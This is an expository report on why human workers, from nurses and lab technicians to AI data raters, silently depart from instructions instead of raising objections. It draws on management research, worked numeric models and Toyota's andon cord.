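# Sanctioned escalation channels and silent deviation by human workers

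## What a worker can do with an objection

Most workers eventually get an instruction that looks wrong. They can raise it with somebody, or they can quietly do something else and hand in the result as though they had followed the instruction. Factories, airlines and government offices have spent decades trying to get their staff to raise their objections. People who write, rate and check material for artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face the same choice.

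The *task owner* is the person or organisation that gives the instruction and relies on the result. An *escalation channel* is an approved way for a worker to raise an objection or doubt with someone who has the authority to act on it. A well-known example is the cord that Toyota assembly workers pull to call for help. *Silent deviation* is when a worker knowingly departs from an instruction because they think another course is better, and lets the result pass as compliance.

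### Five courses of action

In an invented case, a hospital laboratory requires its technicians to throw away any blood sample more than 48 hours old. One technician believes that refrigerated samples keep for 72 hours and that the rule needlessly makes patients give blood twice. She receives a refrigerated sample that is 60 hours old.

A laboratory worker who is required to discard a sample because of its age, but thinks the age limit is too strict, has five options. She can comply and throw the sample away. She can comply and object, by throwing it away and then writing to the laboratory manager that the limit is too strict. She can refuse openly, by putting the sample back in the refrigerator and telling the manager that she will not discard it. She can deviate silently, by running the test and falsely entering the sample's age as 47 hours. Or she can leave for another department or employer.

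If the technician complies, a bad rule may survive for years, but the laboratory's records are at least true. Silent deviation is worse for the manager in this respect, because the records show the rule in force when she has stopped following it, and nobody has told the manager. If old samples do start to give false results, nobody will think to check their age. And if she is right about the rule, patients avoid a second needle only when she is on shift.

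The best-known scheme for sorting such responses comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book on what customers and members do when a firm, public service or other organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for change, which he called voice. Loyalty, in his scheme, is the attachment that makes people less willing to leave and so gives voice a chance to work.

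In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), an essay looking back at his book of the same name, Hirschman decided that his advocacy of voice had been "too timid". One reason was that complaints educate producers far better than departures do. A complaint can explain in detail what went wrong, whereas he saw only "bareness and blankness" in a customer's silent exit. His example was day care for small children, a service for which demand arose before anyone really knew how to supply it, so producers needed educating as well as customers needing protection. Exit may not even reveal that customers are unhappy, because when they move among several equally poor suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones.

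Hirschman's customers have no orders to carry out. They cannot stop buying a product while appearing to buy it, so his scheme did not need a category for pretended compliance. Of the technician's options, leaving is exit, complying while objecting is voice, and open refusal is a stronger form of voice. Plain compliance has no clear place in the scheme, since it could come from loyalty, fear or indifference, and silent deviation has no place at all. Silent deviation also gives the task owner less information than exit usually does, because a manager can count the vacancies when technicians resign.

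Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues (1988), in *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, later expanded the scheme for employees. They made loyalty a separate response, defined as waiting in hope that things improve. They also added neglect, which means letting things slide through lower effort, lateness, absence or more mistakes. They arranged the four responses along two dimensions, active to passive and constructive to destructive, where "constructive" refers to the worker's relationship with the employer.

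Silent deviation still fits the 1988 definitions badly. The technician is taking trouble over the sample, so she is hardly neglecting her work. She may even be using voice, since Rusbult and colleagues count "taking unilateral action to solve problems" as voice, even though she has told nobody. It is clearer to use *voice* for telling someone with authority about a concern or disagreement, and *silence* for keeping a relevant concern to oneself, whether or not one complies.

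The gap shows up in one of their own experiments. Rusbult and colleagues gave 128 psychology students a story about an office worker who is writing a report. The worker's supervisor has said to organise it in whatever way seems best, but the office manager reads the draft and hands over a long list of changes, which the worker doesn't think much of. The worker is torn between making the changes and finishing the report as planned. The students rated how likely they would be to react in each of 17 ways, which included talking to the supervisor or the office manager, quitting, waiting for the problem to go away, and taking a lot of breaks. No item covered finishing the report as planned and keeping quiet about it, although finishing it as planned was one of the two options the worker was torn between.

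The students' average score for voice lay between 6.2 and 6.8 on a nine-point scale, and for neglect between 2.6 and 3.2, whether the job was good or mediocre, their service long or short, and the rival offer attractive or poor. So students who imagine themselves in an office expect to speak up, but these figures don't show how many of them would have appeared to agree with the manager and carried on as before.

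### What counts as silent deviation

A worker deviates silently when they know the instruction, depart from it because they judge another course to be better, and do not tell the task owner. The technician who enters 47 hours meets all three conditions, but with small changes to her story she would no longer meet one or another of them.

Suppose the technician counts the 48 hours from the sample's arrival at the laboratory, while the manager meant them to run from the moment the nurse drew the blood. This is an honest misreading, because she believes she is following the rule but doesn't know what it requires. If she knows the rule but misreads a smudged date on a label and tests an expired sample, she has made an error that involved no judgement about the rule. A lazy technician stops looking at the dates because looking is tedious, and a saboteur lets expired samples through because a rival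 laboratory is paying for bad results. Both know the rule and hide what they do, but neither acts on a view of what would be better for the work. Open refusal differs from silent deviation only in being disclosed, since the manager knows where the sample is and why.

Unless the worker openly refuses, the manager finds an expired sample with a result attached, whatever the cause. But the remedies have little in common. Misreading calls for clearer wording in the rules, error for better labels, laziness for supervision, and sabotage for dismissal. Only silent deviation gives the manager a reason to reconsider the 48-hour rule or explain it.

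Laziness is the hardest motive to distinguish from a real objection, because tedious rules are so often pointless too. A reasonable test is whether the worker would still depart from the instruction if following it took no effort. Only the worker can answer that, and may not always do so honestly.

The definition does not require the worker to be right. One of the substances the laboratory measures may break down after two days even in a refrigerator, without the technician knowing it. The definition also does not cover every *workaround*, an improvised way past an obstacle in a procedure. A technician who borrows a colleague's badge because the card reader has rejected hers may not object to the rule about badges.

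Management researchers use a related term, pro-social rule breaking. In *Breaking rules for the right reasons*, Dahling, Chau and colleagues (2012) describe it as a form of "constructive deviance" in which people deliberately break rules in the interest of the organisation or its stakeholders. It overlaps heavily with silent deviation, but their description does not include concealment. For example, a clerk who waives a late fee for a bereaved customer and notes it in the file has broken a rule pro-socially without hiding it. Findings about pro-social rule breaking are therefore much more useful for explaining why workers depart from instructions than why they keep quiet afterwards.

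Political philosophers have given concealment more weight. In the text reproduced in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, Rawls treats civil disobedience as a public act, done "with fair notice". He calls principled refusal "conscientious evasion" when the refuser hides it. Henry David Thoreau practised both. He publicised his refusal to pay tax but kept quiet about his help to escaped slaves, whom disclosure would have endangered. Open refusal at work resembles his tax protest, and silent deviation resembles his help to the slaves, so concealment should not be treated as a fault in itself.

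### Where people sit in an AI pipeline

A *human-in-the-loop pipeline* is a process for training, testing or running an AI system in which people supply judgements that the system depends on. Those people do several different jobs.

To turn a raw language model into a usable assistant, developers pay some workers to write good answers to sample prompts, then train the model to imitate those answers. Other workers compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer. They then train the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the textbook chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert explains that developers use it because nobody can write down precisely what people want from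 an answer, and recognizing a good answer is much easier than composing one. Ordinary users also supply ratings when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

Content moderators decide whether a post, image or conversation breaks a policy, and companies can use their decisions to train automatic filters. An *operator* works with a system already in use and may accept or reject its recommendations, like a bank employee who reviews payments that a fraud model has blocked. An operator who departs from a recommendation makes an *override*. Many overrides are legitimate, since the employer put the operator there to make them.

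A *rater* or *labeller* is anyone who scores, ranks or tags data under written guidelines, for training or for testing. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on the quality of such work and interviewed ten researchers who had done or managed it. They divide the tasks into labelling (what species is this plant?), evaluation (which answer is better?) and production (write a caption for this video). The steps are much the same in each field they looked at. Someone designs the task and writes the guidelines, recruits workers, collects their judgements, checks the quality and settles the final label for each item, often by keeping the majority's choice.

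A vendor commonly stands between the rater and the AI company that owns the task. Lambert describes how the company and the vendor agree on the instructions in intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. A typical contract for preference data runs for six weeks, with a delivery every week. Raters send back little information. In one early project at Anthropic, labellers recorded on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one answer to the other, and they could add notes. To train the reward model, the developers kept only which of the two answers the labeller preferred.

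This is close to Hirschman's day-care case. The company pays for human judgement because it cannot fully specify what it wants, so some of its guidelines will be wrong. The raters are well placed to notice which guidelines are wrong because they read the items all day.

### A worked illustration

In an invented example, a company is preparing data to teach a model to avoid harmful answers, and its guidelines tell raters to mark as harmful every answer that states a medicine dose. The data includes 200 answers that state a dose, all accurately. For each item, the vendor picks three raters at random from a large pool, and the company keeps the majority's label. Seventy per cent of the raters follow the rule. The other 30% think the rule is wrong because a correct dose can keep somebody safe, so they mark these answers harmless and say nothing.

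The majority label breaks the rule whenever at least two of an item's three raters deviate. The chance that exactly two deviate is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189, with the factor of 3 because any of the three could be the one who follows the rule. The chance that all three deviate is 0.3³ = 0.027. The total is 0.216, so the majority label breaks the rule on 21.6% of the items, or about 43 of the 200.

| Raters who mark the answer harmless | Chance | Expected items out of 200 | Label the company keeps |
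|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 69 | Harmful |
| One | 44.1% | 88 | Harmful |
| Two | 18.9% | 38 | Harmless |
| Three | 2.7% | 5 | Harmless |

The raters split on about 126 items, and anyone who opens the file can see those disagreements. On about five more, they all chose a label that breaks the rule, and a quality check based on agreement would score those five as the best data in the set. The effect of an objection also depends heavily on the share of raters who dissent. If a fraction *p* of the raters deviates, the majority label breaks the rule on a fraction 3*p*² − 2*p*³ of the items. At 10%, this is 2.8%, or about six items, so majority voting removes nearly all the effect of a small minority's objection. At 50%, the majority label breaks the rule on half of the items.

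The file gives no reason for the disagreement. Harvey and colleagues list five sources of trouble in annotated data: error, ambiguous instructions, items that contain too little information, subjectivity, and annotators who are wrong for the task. They do not list conscious disagreement with the rule. Since they define error as an annotator's failure to follow instructions, the dissenting raters would most naturally be counted under error. The remedies they suggest for error are retraining, feedback and removing annotators, all of which the company could apply without examining its rule.

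A cleverer analysis wouldn't settle the matter either. If the same 30% had no objection and had simply taken the rule to cover only *inaccurate* doses, they would have marked the same answers harmless, and the file would be identical. Harvey and colleagues recommend giving annotators the same items again later to see whether they repeat their answers. That would expose random slips, but it wouldn't distinguish raters who misunderstand the rule from raters who reject it, because both would answer consistently.

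If three of the dissenters had each written a sentence to the company saying that the dose is correct, that the person asking may need it, and that the guidelines make them call it harmful, the company would know the cause. It might then narrow the rule to inaccurate doses, or keep the rule and explain the reason for it, perhaps that the model cannot distinguish an adult patient from a small child. Given that explanation, some of the 30% would probably start to follow the rule.

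## Silent deviation and why workers choose it

The raters who quietly marked dose answers as harmless are fictional, and so is their 30% share. An employer can't look up the real figure for its own staff, because people who pass off their own judgement as compliance don't report it. The best evidence comes from researchers who watched people work, and much of it concerns hospital nurses. Nurses do a lot that looks like silent deviation, but close observation shows that most of it involves no objection to any rule.

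### Quick fixes on hospital wards

For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours, then interviewed twelve nurses. They chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so badly run wards cannot easily explain the results. They recorded 194 failures. In 28, somebody had done a task wrongly or needlessly. In the other 166, which they called problems, a nurse could not do a task as planned because something was missing, broken, late or in the way.

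For 93% of the problems, the nurse did what was needed to keep caring for the patient, without telling anyone or looking into the cause. One night nurse on a cancer ward ran out of clean linen, so she took some from another unit.

The other 7% of responses drew somebody's attention to the problem, and the researchers counted even a single phone call. In one case, an inexperienced intensive-care nurse had brought a sleeping two-year-old to the cancer ward and left him there in his specialised bed, which intensive care soon wanted back. The ward nurse returned the bed and rang the intensive-care manager to explain what had happened, so that the new nurse would not do it again. She began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

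Reporting a problem may not get it fixed. A 2001 paper by Tucker and colleagues found that nurses passed on only 7% of problems, and according to PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, the system changed in only one instance.

The nurse without linen did not object to the rule that patients get clean sheets, so her trip was a workaround and not a silent deviation. The same is true of nearly everything Tucker and Edmondson describe. Their study is still useful here because these nurses had so little to hide. Mentioning a linen shortage is about as safe as speaking up at work gets, yet they hardly ever did it. The same people seem unlikely to volunteer that a manager's rule is wrong. However, a missing sheet is a small problem that is over in minutes, whereas a nurse who disagrees with a rule may encounter it on every shift and eventually say so.

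### Spare wristbands

A barcode medication system gives nurses a much more explicit instruction. Before giving a medicine, the nurse scans the barcodes on its packet and on the patient's wristband. The software compares both with the doctor's order and raises an alert if either does not match. The nurse must then change course, or override the alert and give a reason, which the system logs.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how nurses at five American hospitals used barcode systems for giving medication between 2003 and 2006. They made 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings and reviewed logs. They found 15 kinds of workaround, with 31 probable causes.

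Nurses stuck spare copies of patients' wristband barcodes on doorjambs, carts, clipboards and supply cupboards, and some wore a set of them on a belt ring or up a sleeve. Scanning one of these copies creates a log entry that looks like a bedside check. Other nurses who had several packets to give scanned one of them repeatedly, assuming the rest were identical.

Overrides are much easier to count. In December 2005, nurses at four of the hospitals overrode the system for 10.3% of the medications they charted and 4.2% of the patients. Nurses gave a reason for each override, so these departures were not silent, but the reasons were often uninformative. For about 24,600 of the roughly 31,800 medication overrides, the nurse reported only that the barcode would not scan, without saying whether the label or the scanner was at fault. Only four overrides that month, counting both patients and medications,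 had a reason such as "no need to scan". This doesn't show that objections were rare, because a nurse who uses a spare wristband she keeps on her belt has no alert to override and never has to write down what she thinks of the procedure.

Most of the 31 causes were obstacles. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries died, carts would not fit through the door, and the pharmacy sent tablets of the wrong size. A few causes involved a judgement about the rule. Koppel and colleagues give the example of waking a patient to scan a wristband before starting an intravenous medicine, which a nurse might reasonably think inappropriate. A nurse who therefore lets the patient sleep and scans the copy of the wristband on the doorjamb is deviating silently. Koppel and colleagues don't report how many nurses deviated for this reason.

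Staff frequently reported the workarounds and their causes, committees routinely discussed them, and the vendors knew about many of them. Managers could therefore know that nurses were scanning doorjambs and still be unable to tell which of the thousands of log entries were genuine.

Nurses who skipped the bedside scan also lost a check against errors. Over a later year, the four hospitals logged 23,828 alerts after which the user apparently changed the medicine or the patient, nearly four for every thousand scans. A nurse who scans the copy of the patient's barcode on the doorjamb gets no alert if she then gives the medicine to the wrong person in the room.

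The obstacles remain even though the equipment of the 2000s has been replaced. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review of qualitative studies, still reports missing or unusable barcodes, inflexible systems and distractions on the ward. Researchers in this field tend to define workarounds as responses to obstacles. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, which used disguised observers in four Dutch hospitals, defines them as informal, temporary ways of handling exceptions to normal procedure. An observer using that definition has no reason to ask whether the nurse agrees with the procedure. *I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the nurse's own view, and its subtitle refers to the tension of using workarounds to be a "good nurse".

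### Officials who object to the policy

Government offices provide much clearer cases of objection. The public administration scholar Rosemary O'Leary uses the term *guerrilla government* for public servants who work against the wishes of their superiors, usually without going public. She first encountered this as a 28-year-old manager at a state environmental agency, when her boss yelled at her to fire an employee who was leaking data and secretly working with environmental groups.

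Workers who silently deviate have good reason to avoid researchers, so O'Leary borrowed methods from studies of other hidden groups, such as crack dealers and tax evaders. She built case studies from interviews, questionnaires, published accounts and her own observation. In one, staff at the Seattle office of the US Environmental Protection Agency under President Reagan agreed on a common strategy without their political appointees' knowledge, and did not carry out orders they disagreed with. In another, the Japanese diplomat Chiune Sugihara secretly signed an estimated 10,000 visas to save Jewish refugees during the Second World War.

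O'Leary's guerrillas object to a policy almost by definition, whereas the nurses mostly did not. She chose her cases because somebody had worked covertly, so they can't be used to estimate what share of officials behave this way. The cases also cover more than silent deviation. One technique on her list, obeying superiors in public and disobeying them in private, fits the definition exactly. Leaking to a newspaper is also covert, but the leaker may still do the assigned work as instructed. Some of the motives O'Leary mentions don't fit either, such as the spite of officials who hold up a permit. Whether covert dissent can be justified is a separate question, and the Sugihara case alone shows that it has no quick answer.

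According to O'Leary, four conditions tend to encourage guerrilla activity: opportunities to dissent inside the organisation are few or shrinking, open dissent seems likely to have worse consequences than working covertly, the issue touches deeply held values, and resigning would harm the policy the official cares about. Many of the guerrillas she studied had tried dissenting openly first. They were experienced people who said they had banged their heads against the wall for years, so their belief that speaking up was useless had at least some basis in experience.

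### How a mended case hides a fault

When workers fix a problem quietly, they usually solve it for the case at hand. If a ward runs out of linen and a nurse borrows some from another unit, the patient gets clean sheets, but the other unit is left short. The people who supply the linen don't learn about the shortage, so the ward will run out again. Tucker and Edmondson estimated that nurses lost 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift to coping with failures that the hospital could have removed, at a cost of $256,000 a year in nursing time for a 200-bed hospital.

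The quick fix also makes a report less likely next time. It takes time that the nurse could have spent tracing the cause, and over the years it tires her out. Seven of nine interviewed nurses also said they felt gratified when they found a way around an obstacle. The ward therefore seems to be coping, and managers can easily mistake the absence of complaints for an absence of problems.

False records do a different kind of damage by misleading people who rely on them later. Koppel and colleagues describe a nurse who has an order for 4 mg of morphine and a syringe that holds 10 mg. She scans the syringe and gives 4 mg as ordered, but the system records 10 mg. Correcting the entry takes several extra steps, so some nurses leave it. A doctor who later uses the chart to judge how much morphine the patient needs will start from the wrong dose.

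When a worker does reject the rule, falsifying the record can help keep it in place. If the laboratory technician records samples older than 48 hours as 47 hours old and they all give sound results, her manager may well credit the 48-hour limit, even though those results are the best available evidence against it.

### Fear and futility

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees, all part-time business students, about why they keep quiet at work. Of these, 34 recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common concern was the poor performance of a colleague or superior. The concern closest to this report's subject was disagreement with company policies or decisions, which 22.5% of the interviewees had felt unable to raise.

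The interviewees mentioned these worries about what would happen if they spoke, and many gave more than one:

| Expected result of speaking up | Share of the 40 employees |
|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker, complainer or the like | 30% |
| It would damage a relationship they relied on | 27.5% |
| It would make no difference | 25% |
| They would lose a job or promotion, or suffer some other punishment | 22.5% |
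| It would upset or harm somebody else | 20% |

The sample is small and comes from one university's business students, so the exact order may mean little, but formal punishment is only one of several worries. A company that forbids managers to sack people for speaking up can hardly stop colleagues from finding those people tiresome. Milliken and colleagues speculate that once people think of somebody as a troublemaker, they stop sharing information and favours with that person, whose work then becomes harder and may actually get worse. One woman at a consulting firm was afraid of becoming "an outcast in the family" and wasn't worried about promotion.

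Researchers have names for the two main kinds of reason. *Defensive silence* comes from fear and protects the speaker. *Acquiescent silence* comes from futility, the feeling that there is no point in trying. The nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study gave signs of both. They thought that asking for help could look like incompetence, and one recalled that colleagues used to suggest changes: "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying." The distinction matters in practice, because a guarantee of confidentiality does nothing for workers who expect no reply, and a manager who acts on every complaint may still frighten people by shouting at them first. (Junior aircrew have kept quiet about a captain's mistakes for similar reasons.)

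Workers can speak up often and still withhold a lot, so getting them to talk more won't necessarily reduce what they hold back. In *Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of only −0.15 between voice (speaking up) and silence (withholding). How often employees speak up therefore accounts for only about 2% of the variation in how much they withhold. Voice was more closely related to *perceived impact*, the belief that one can make a difference, while silence was more closely related to *psychological safety*, the belief that one can take a risk in front of colleagues without ridicule or punishment. Sherf and colleagues found the same pattern when they followed a panel of workers for six months. In a second meta-analysis, *When Is Silence Golden* (2022), Hao and colleagues similarly found that factors such as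 autonomy explained much of the variation in voice, and factors such as psychological safety explained much of the variation in silence.

A full suggestion box is evidence that staff like to make suggestions, but the same people may be hiding their objections to a rule their manager favours.

*Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) combined 84 studies with 34,975 participants. Burnout had a correlation of 0.43 with silence and −0.28 with voice, and the authors suggest that reducing silence would do more against burnout than encouraging voice. They may be right, but a correlation cannot show which comes first. Holding back an objection may wear people down, and worn-out people may also lack the energy to object. Tucker and Edmondson thought that burnout both resulted from quick fixes and discouraged nurses from doing anything more.

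None of these averages measures what the silent employees did next. An employee who keeps quiet and obeys gets the same silence score as one who keeps quiet and disobeys. The research therefore explains quite well why workers don't speak up, but largely leaves open why some of them then deviate.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

Employees decide whether to speak up based on what they think will happen, and they may never have tested those expectations. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) use the title term for the beliefs people take for granted about the risks and proprieties of speaking up. In the first of four studies, they interviewed employees at a large corporation and found them reluctant to voice even suggestions meant to help the company. In the second, they used a survey to find out whether people hold the same beliefs more generally.

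Detert and Edmondson identified five such beliefs:

- People who helped to create a process will take offence if somebody suggests changing it.
- You should not raise a problem until you have solid data or a solution.
- You should not raise a problem with your boss in front of people who are more senior still.
- You should not embarrass your boss before the group by speaking up without warning.
- Speaking up will harm your career.

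At least two of these seriously hinder anybody who objects to an instruction. The person who can change the rule is often the person who wrote it, and so the one most likely to take offence. The demand for solid data can also be impossible to meet. Our technician would need results from samples between 48 and 72 hours old, and she cannot collect any without breaking the rule or getting permission. A worker who believes that objections need proof may therefore find it easier to deviate silently than to start a conversation.

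None of the five beliefs is foolish. Some bosses do take offence, and some of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed had learned this from experience. One man offered new ideas at a meeting and got unkind emails in reply. Others had learned from what happened to colleagues. A woman at a financial firm knew that a colleague had already raised her concern and that the boss had answered, "you got what you deserved. Don't expect any more." She concluded that she would get nowhere. She may have been right about that boss, but people carry such conclusions to the next one. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, describes employees as absorbing these beliefs from their dealings with authority over time, so even a reasonable new manager may inherit a silent staff.

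A worker who thinks that objecting is dangerous doesn't object, and never sees that belief fail. Nothing bad happens, so she has no reason to change her mind. Fear makes this worse because, as Milliken and colleagues point out, frightened people more readily remember whatever confirms their fear.

Managers see the matter very differently. O'Leary surveyed senior current and former managers, mostly from American public administration, and 213 of the 216 who replied said that dissent, properly managed, is both positive and essential to a healthy organisation. Employees are probably too pessimistic, and managers probably favour dissent more in a survey than in practice, but the figures can't separate the two effects. *What You Still Can't Say at Work*, a 2025 column in MIT Sloan Management Review, suggests that the gap has not closed since. It opens with remarks that the writer bets readers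 cannot make at work, including that staff do not trust key leaders.

### A simple model of the choice

A small model with invented numbers helps show how these reasons work together. The technician is now deciding whether to speak to her manager or make a false entry in the records.

If she deviates silently, she gets her own *n* cases right, and each is worth *b* to her. In each case there is a chance *d* that somebody catches her, and then she suffers a penalty *s*. Deviating is therefore worth *n*(*b* − *ds*). If she speaks, she pays a cost *c*, perhaps in goodwill, and has a chance *p* of getting the rule changed. The change would put right *N* cases that she cares about, including those that her colleagues handle. She complies while she waits for the answer, and goes on complying if it is no, so speaking brings her nothing unless the rule changes. Speaking beats deviating when

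*pNb* − *c* > *n*(*b* − *ds*)

Suppose each correct case is worth 10 to her, and she expects five samples past the limit on her own shifts and 50 across the laboratory. If she deviates silently, the chance of detection is 5% per case and the penalty is 40, so the expected penalty per case is 0.05 × 40 = 2. Each deviation is therefore worth 8, and all five are worth 40. If she speaks up, she loses 3 but may gain correct results for all 50 samples, so speaking is worth 500*p* − 3, where *p* is the probability that her manager accepts the objection. This exceeds 40 when *p* is above 43/500, or about 0.09, so she should speak up if she thinks her manager accepts at least one objection in ten.

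Now suppose she cares only about her own five samples. Speaking is then worth just 50*p* − 3, and she should speak only if *p*, her chance of success, exceeds 43/50, or 0.86.

The table shows how the required chance of success changes when one number varies and the others stay fixed. "Never" means that even certain success would not be enough.

| Situation | She cares about all 50 cases | She cares only about her own 5 |
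|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Speaking costs nothing | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Speaking costs 30 | 0.14 | Never |
| The answer comes after half the cases have passed | 0.17 | Never |
| The chance of detection doubles to 10% | 0.07 | 0.66 |

The number of cases the worker cares about matters more than any other factor in the table. This fits the hospital wards well. The nurses Tucker and Edmondson studied were devoted to the patients in front of them, ate hurried lunches and stayed late without pay. In the model, a worker who thinks only of today's patients has little reason to spend effort on next year's. Speaking up is far more attractive to a worker who also cares about other people's cases or expects to stay in the job for a long time.

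With these numbers, removing the penalty for speaking up changes little, because the main thing the technician gives up by speaking is the chance to do it her own way at once. But if objecting could ruin her standing, and the penalty were 200, she would need an almost one in two chance of success to justify speaking, even if she cared about all 50 cases. If she cared only about her own five, any penalty above 10 would rule out speaking altogether.

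The manager's responsiveness affects the technician's choice through her estimate of *p*, the chance that an objection is accepted, even if that estimate is wrong. Suppose the manager accepts 30% of objections. Speaking is then worth 147 to a technician who cares about all 50 cases, compared with 40 for deviating. If she believes the chance is only 5%, she values speaking at 22, so she deviates and never discovers her mistake. Managers can correct such beliefs by letting everybody see which objections have changed a rule. They can also answer quickly, since a late answer applies to fewer cases.

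Detection is the riskiest of the three to rely on. Raising the chance of detection to 15% cuts the value of deviating to 20, so the technician who values speaking at 22 now speaks. But that works only if she thinks speaking is worthwhile. Suppose speaking costs her 30, with the same 5% chance of success. It is then worth −5, less than the zero she gets by complying and saying nothing. At a 5% chance of detection, she deviates. At 30%, deviating is worth −10, so she complies, throws the samples away and says nothing. The manager gets accurate records but still doesn't hear her objection to the rule.

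The model assumes that the technician calculates calmly. Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to stay silent with this kind of calculation, but they warn that it misses the part emotion plays. The model also leaves out her coworkers. In Milliken and colleagues' interviews, 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet thought that others knew about the same issue and were keeping quiet too. If the technician expects a coworker to complain, her own complaint adds little to the chance of a change, and *p* should count only what she adds. If her coworkers reason the same way, nobody tells the manager.

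## The andon cord

Workers are more likely to raise a problem if doing so is easy and brings a quick answer. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker can call for help with one pull on an overhead rope, the andon cord, and a team leader should arrive within seconds. *Andon* is Japanese for a paper lantern, and in factories it came to mean a signal lamp.

### From the pull to the stop

On a moving line, each worker has a fixed time to do one job on every car before it passes to the next workstation. Miller, in *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?*, gives 55 seconds for Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky. If a worker there finds a seatbelt bolt that won't tighten, this is what happens:

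1. The worker pulls the cord, or in some plants presses a button.
2. The number of the workstation lights up on a large board, and a chime or tune plays.
3. The team leader reads the number, goes to the workstation and helps.
4. If they fix the bolt in time, the leader pulls the cord again, which cancels the stop. The line has kept moving throughout.
5. If they don't, the line stops at the next fixed position, the point at which one complete job ends.

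Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* quotes a Toyota booklet that sets out most of this sequence. Jeffrey Liker and David Meier describe the second pull in a handbook. They put the time between the first pull and the stop at 5 to 30 seconds, according to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory*. Toyota UK says that at Burnaston in England, a pull also restarts a stopped line.

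The short delay before the line stops gives the leader a chance to help and prevents new mistakes. If the line stopped the moment someone pulled the cord, other workers would be halfway through their own jobs, perhaps with three of four bolts in. Restarting is also slow, because everybody has to get back in step.

A stop also halts only one section of the line at first. Toyota divides the line into sections and keeps a few car bodies between them as a buffer. In *Driving continuous improvement*, Smith (2006) reported six to nine bodies in each buffer at Georgetown. At 55 seconds a car, the next section can keep running for roughly five to eight minutes while the one before it is stopped.

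Flinchbaugh's *Use of a Queueing Model to Design a Lean System*, an MIT teaching case, models a plant of this kind to work out how big the sections and buffers should be. Its base case has six sections of 33 workstations, with room for 15 cars in each buffer. It assumes that one call ends in a stop for every 550 completed jobs, a figure based on Toyota data in a 1995 Harvard Business School case. If a "job" means one workstation's work on one car, a given section stops in about 6% of work cycles. If the same 198 workstations formed one unbroken line, calls would stop the whole line in about 30% of cycles. Managers of that line would have far more reason to resent the workers, even if the workers were just as careful.

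### Jidoka

Toyota presents the cord as an application of *jidoka*, loosely "automation with a human touch", the principle that a machine or worker should stop when something is abnormal rather than keep producing bad work. It goes back to Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota group, who in 1896 developed a power loom that stopped when a thread broke. The earliest known andon was on an engine line, probably in the 1950s. According to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?*, a worker who was falling behind pressed a button that lit a yellow lamp. If the team could not catch up by the stopping point, the lamp turned red and the line stopped.

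The website of Toyota's Kentucky plant described an andon alert that stops the line only if the team leader can't solve the problem in time. Many people believe that any pull of the cord stops the whole factory, and Toyota has helped spread that idea. Toyota UK's guide *Andon* says that the alert "automatically halts production". When a reader pointed out the Kentucky description, Toyota replied that "essentially both are correct", then described the same sequence as the Kentucky website.

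Jidoka depends on knowing what is normal, which limits the kinds of objection that workers can raise with the cord. Smith reports that a general manager at Georgetown explained that you fix the rule, follow it, and then try to improve it through *kaizen*, or continuous improvement. If a seatbelt goes in exactly as instructed, nothing abnormal has happened, even if the worker thinks the instructions are wrong. Her natural route is to propose a change through kaizen. The cord therefore suits a nurse who has run out of linen better than a technician who disputes the 48-hour rule. It may still help indirectly, because managers at Georgetown can look up the calls from each workstation, and a cluster of calls from one workstation may mean that the job there is badly designed.

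### Why a call should be cheaper than a stop

Ford had a cord before Toyota did. A 1931 book about the company describes an overhead cord at its River Rouge factory in Dearborn, Michigan, which Ford expected workers to use. According to Lean Blog, pulling it stopped the conveyor at once and lit a lamp in a control room, and a mechanic set out if the stoppage lasted more than two minutes. Toyota's executives studied River Rouge in 1950, but nobody has shown that they copied the cord.

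At River Rouge, a worker could not ask for help without stopping the conveyor. This matters most when the worker isn't sure that anything is wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that a defect costs 500 to fix further down the line, a call for help costs 5 and a stop costs 200. If the worker thinks there is a chance *q* that the part in front of her is defective, letting it pass costs 500*q* on average.

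- Calling pays when 500*q* > 5, so when *q* is above 1%.
- Stopping pays when 500*q* > 200, so when *q* is above 40%.

If the cord can only stop the line, a worker who sees a 30% chance of a defect should let the car go, because keeping quiet saves the plant money. A separate call is worth making when the chance is between 1% and 40%, which probably covers most of the doubts people have at work.

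The team leader may still find a real defect and have to stop the line. The table shows what happens if workers have 100 doubts, each with a 10% chance of being right.

| Response to 100 doubts, 10 of them real defects | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Let every car pass | 5,000 |
| Stop the line every time | 20,000 |
| Call every time, and fix every defect before the line stops | 500 |
| Call every time, and stop the line for each real defect | 2,500 |

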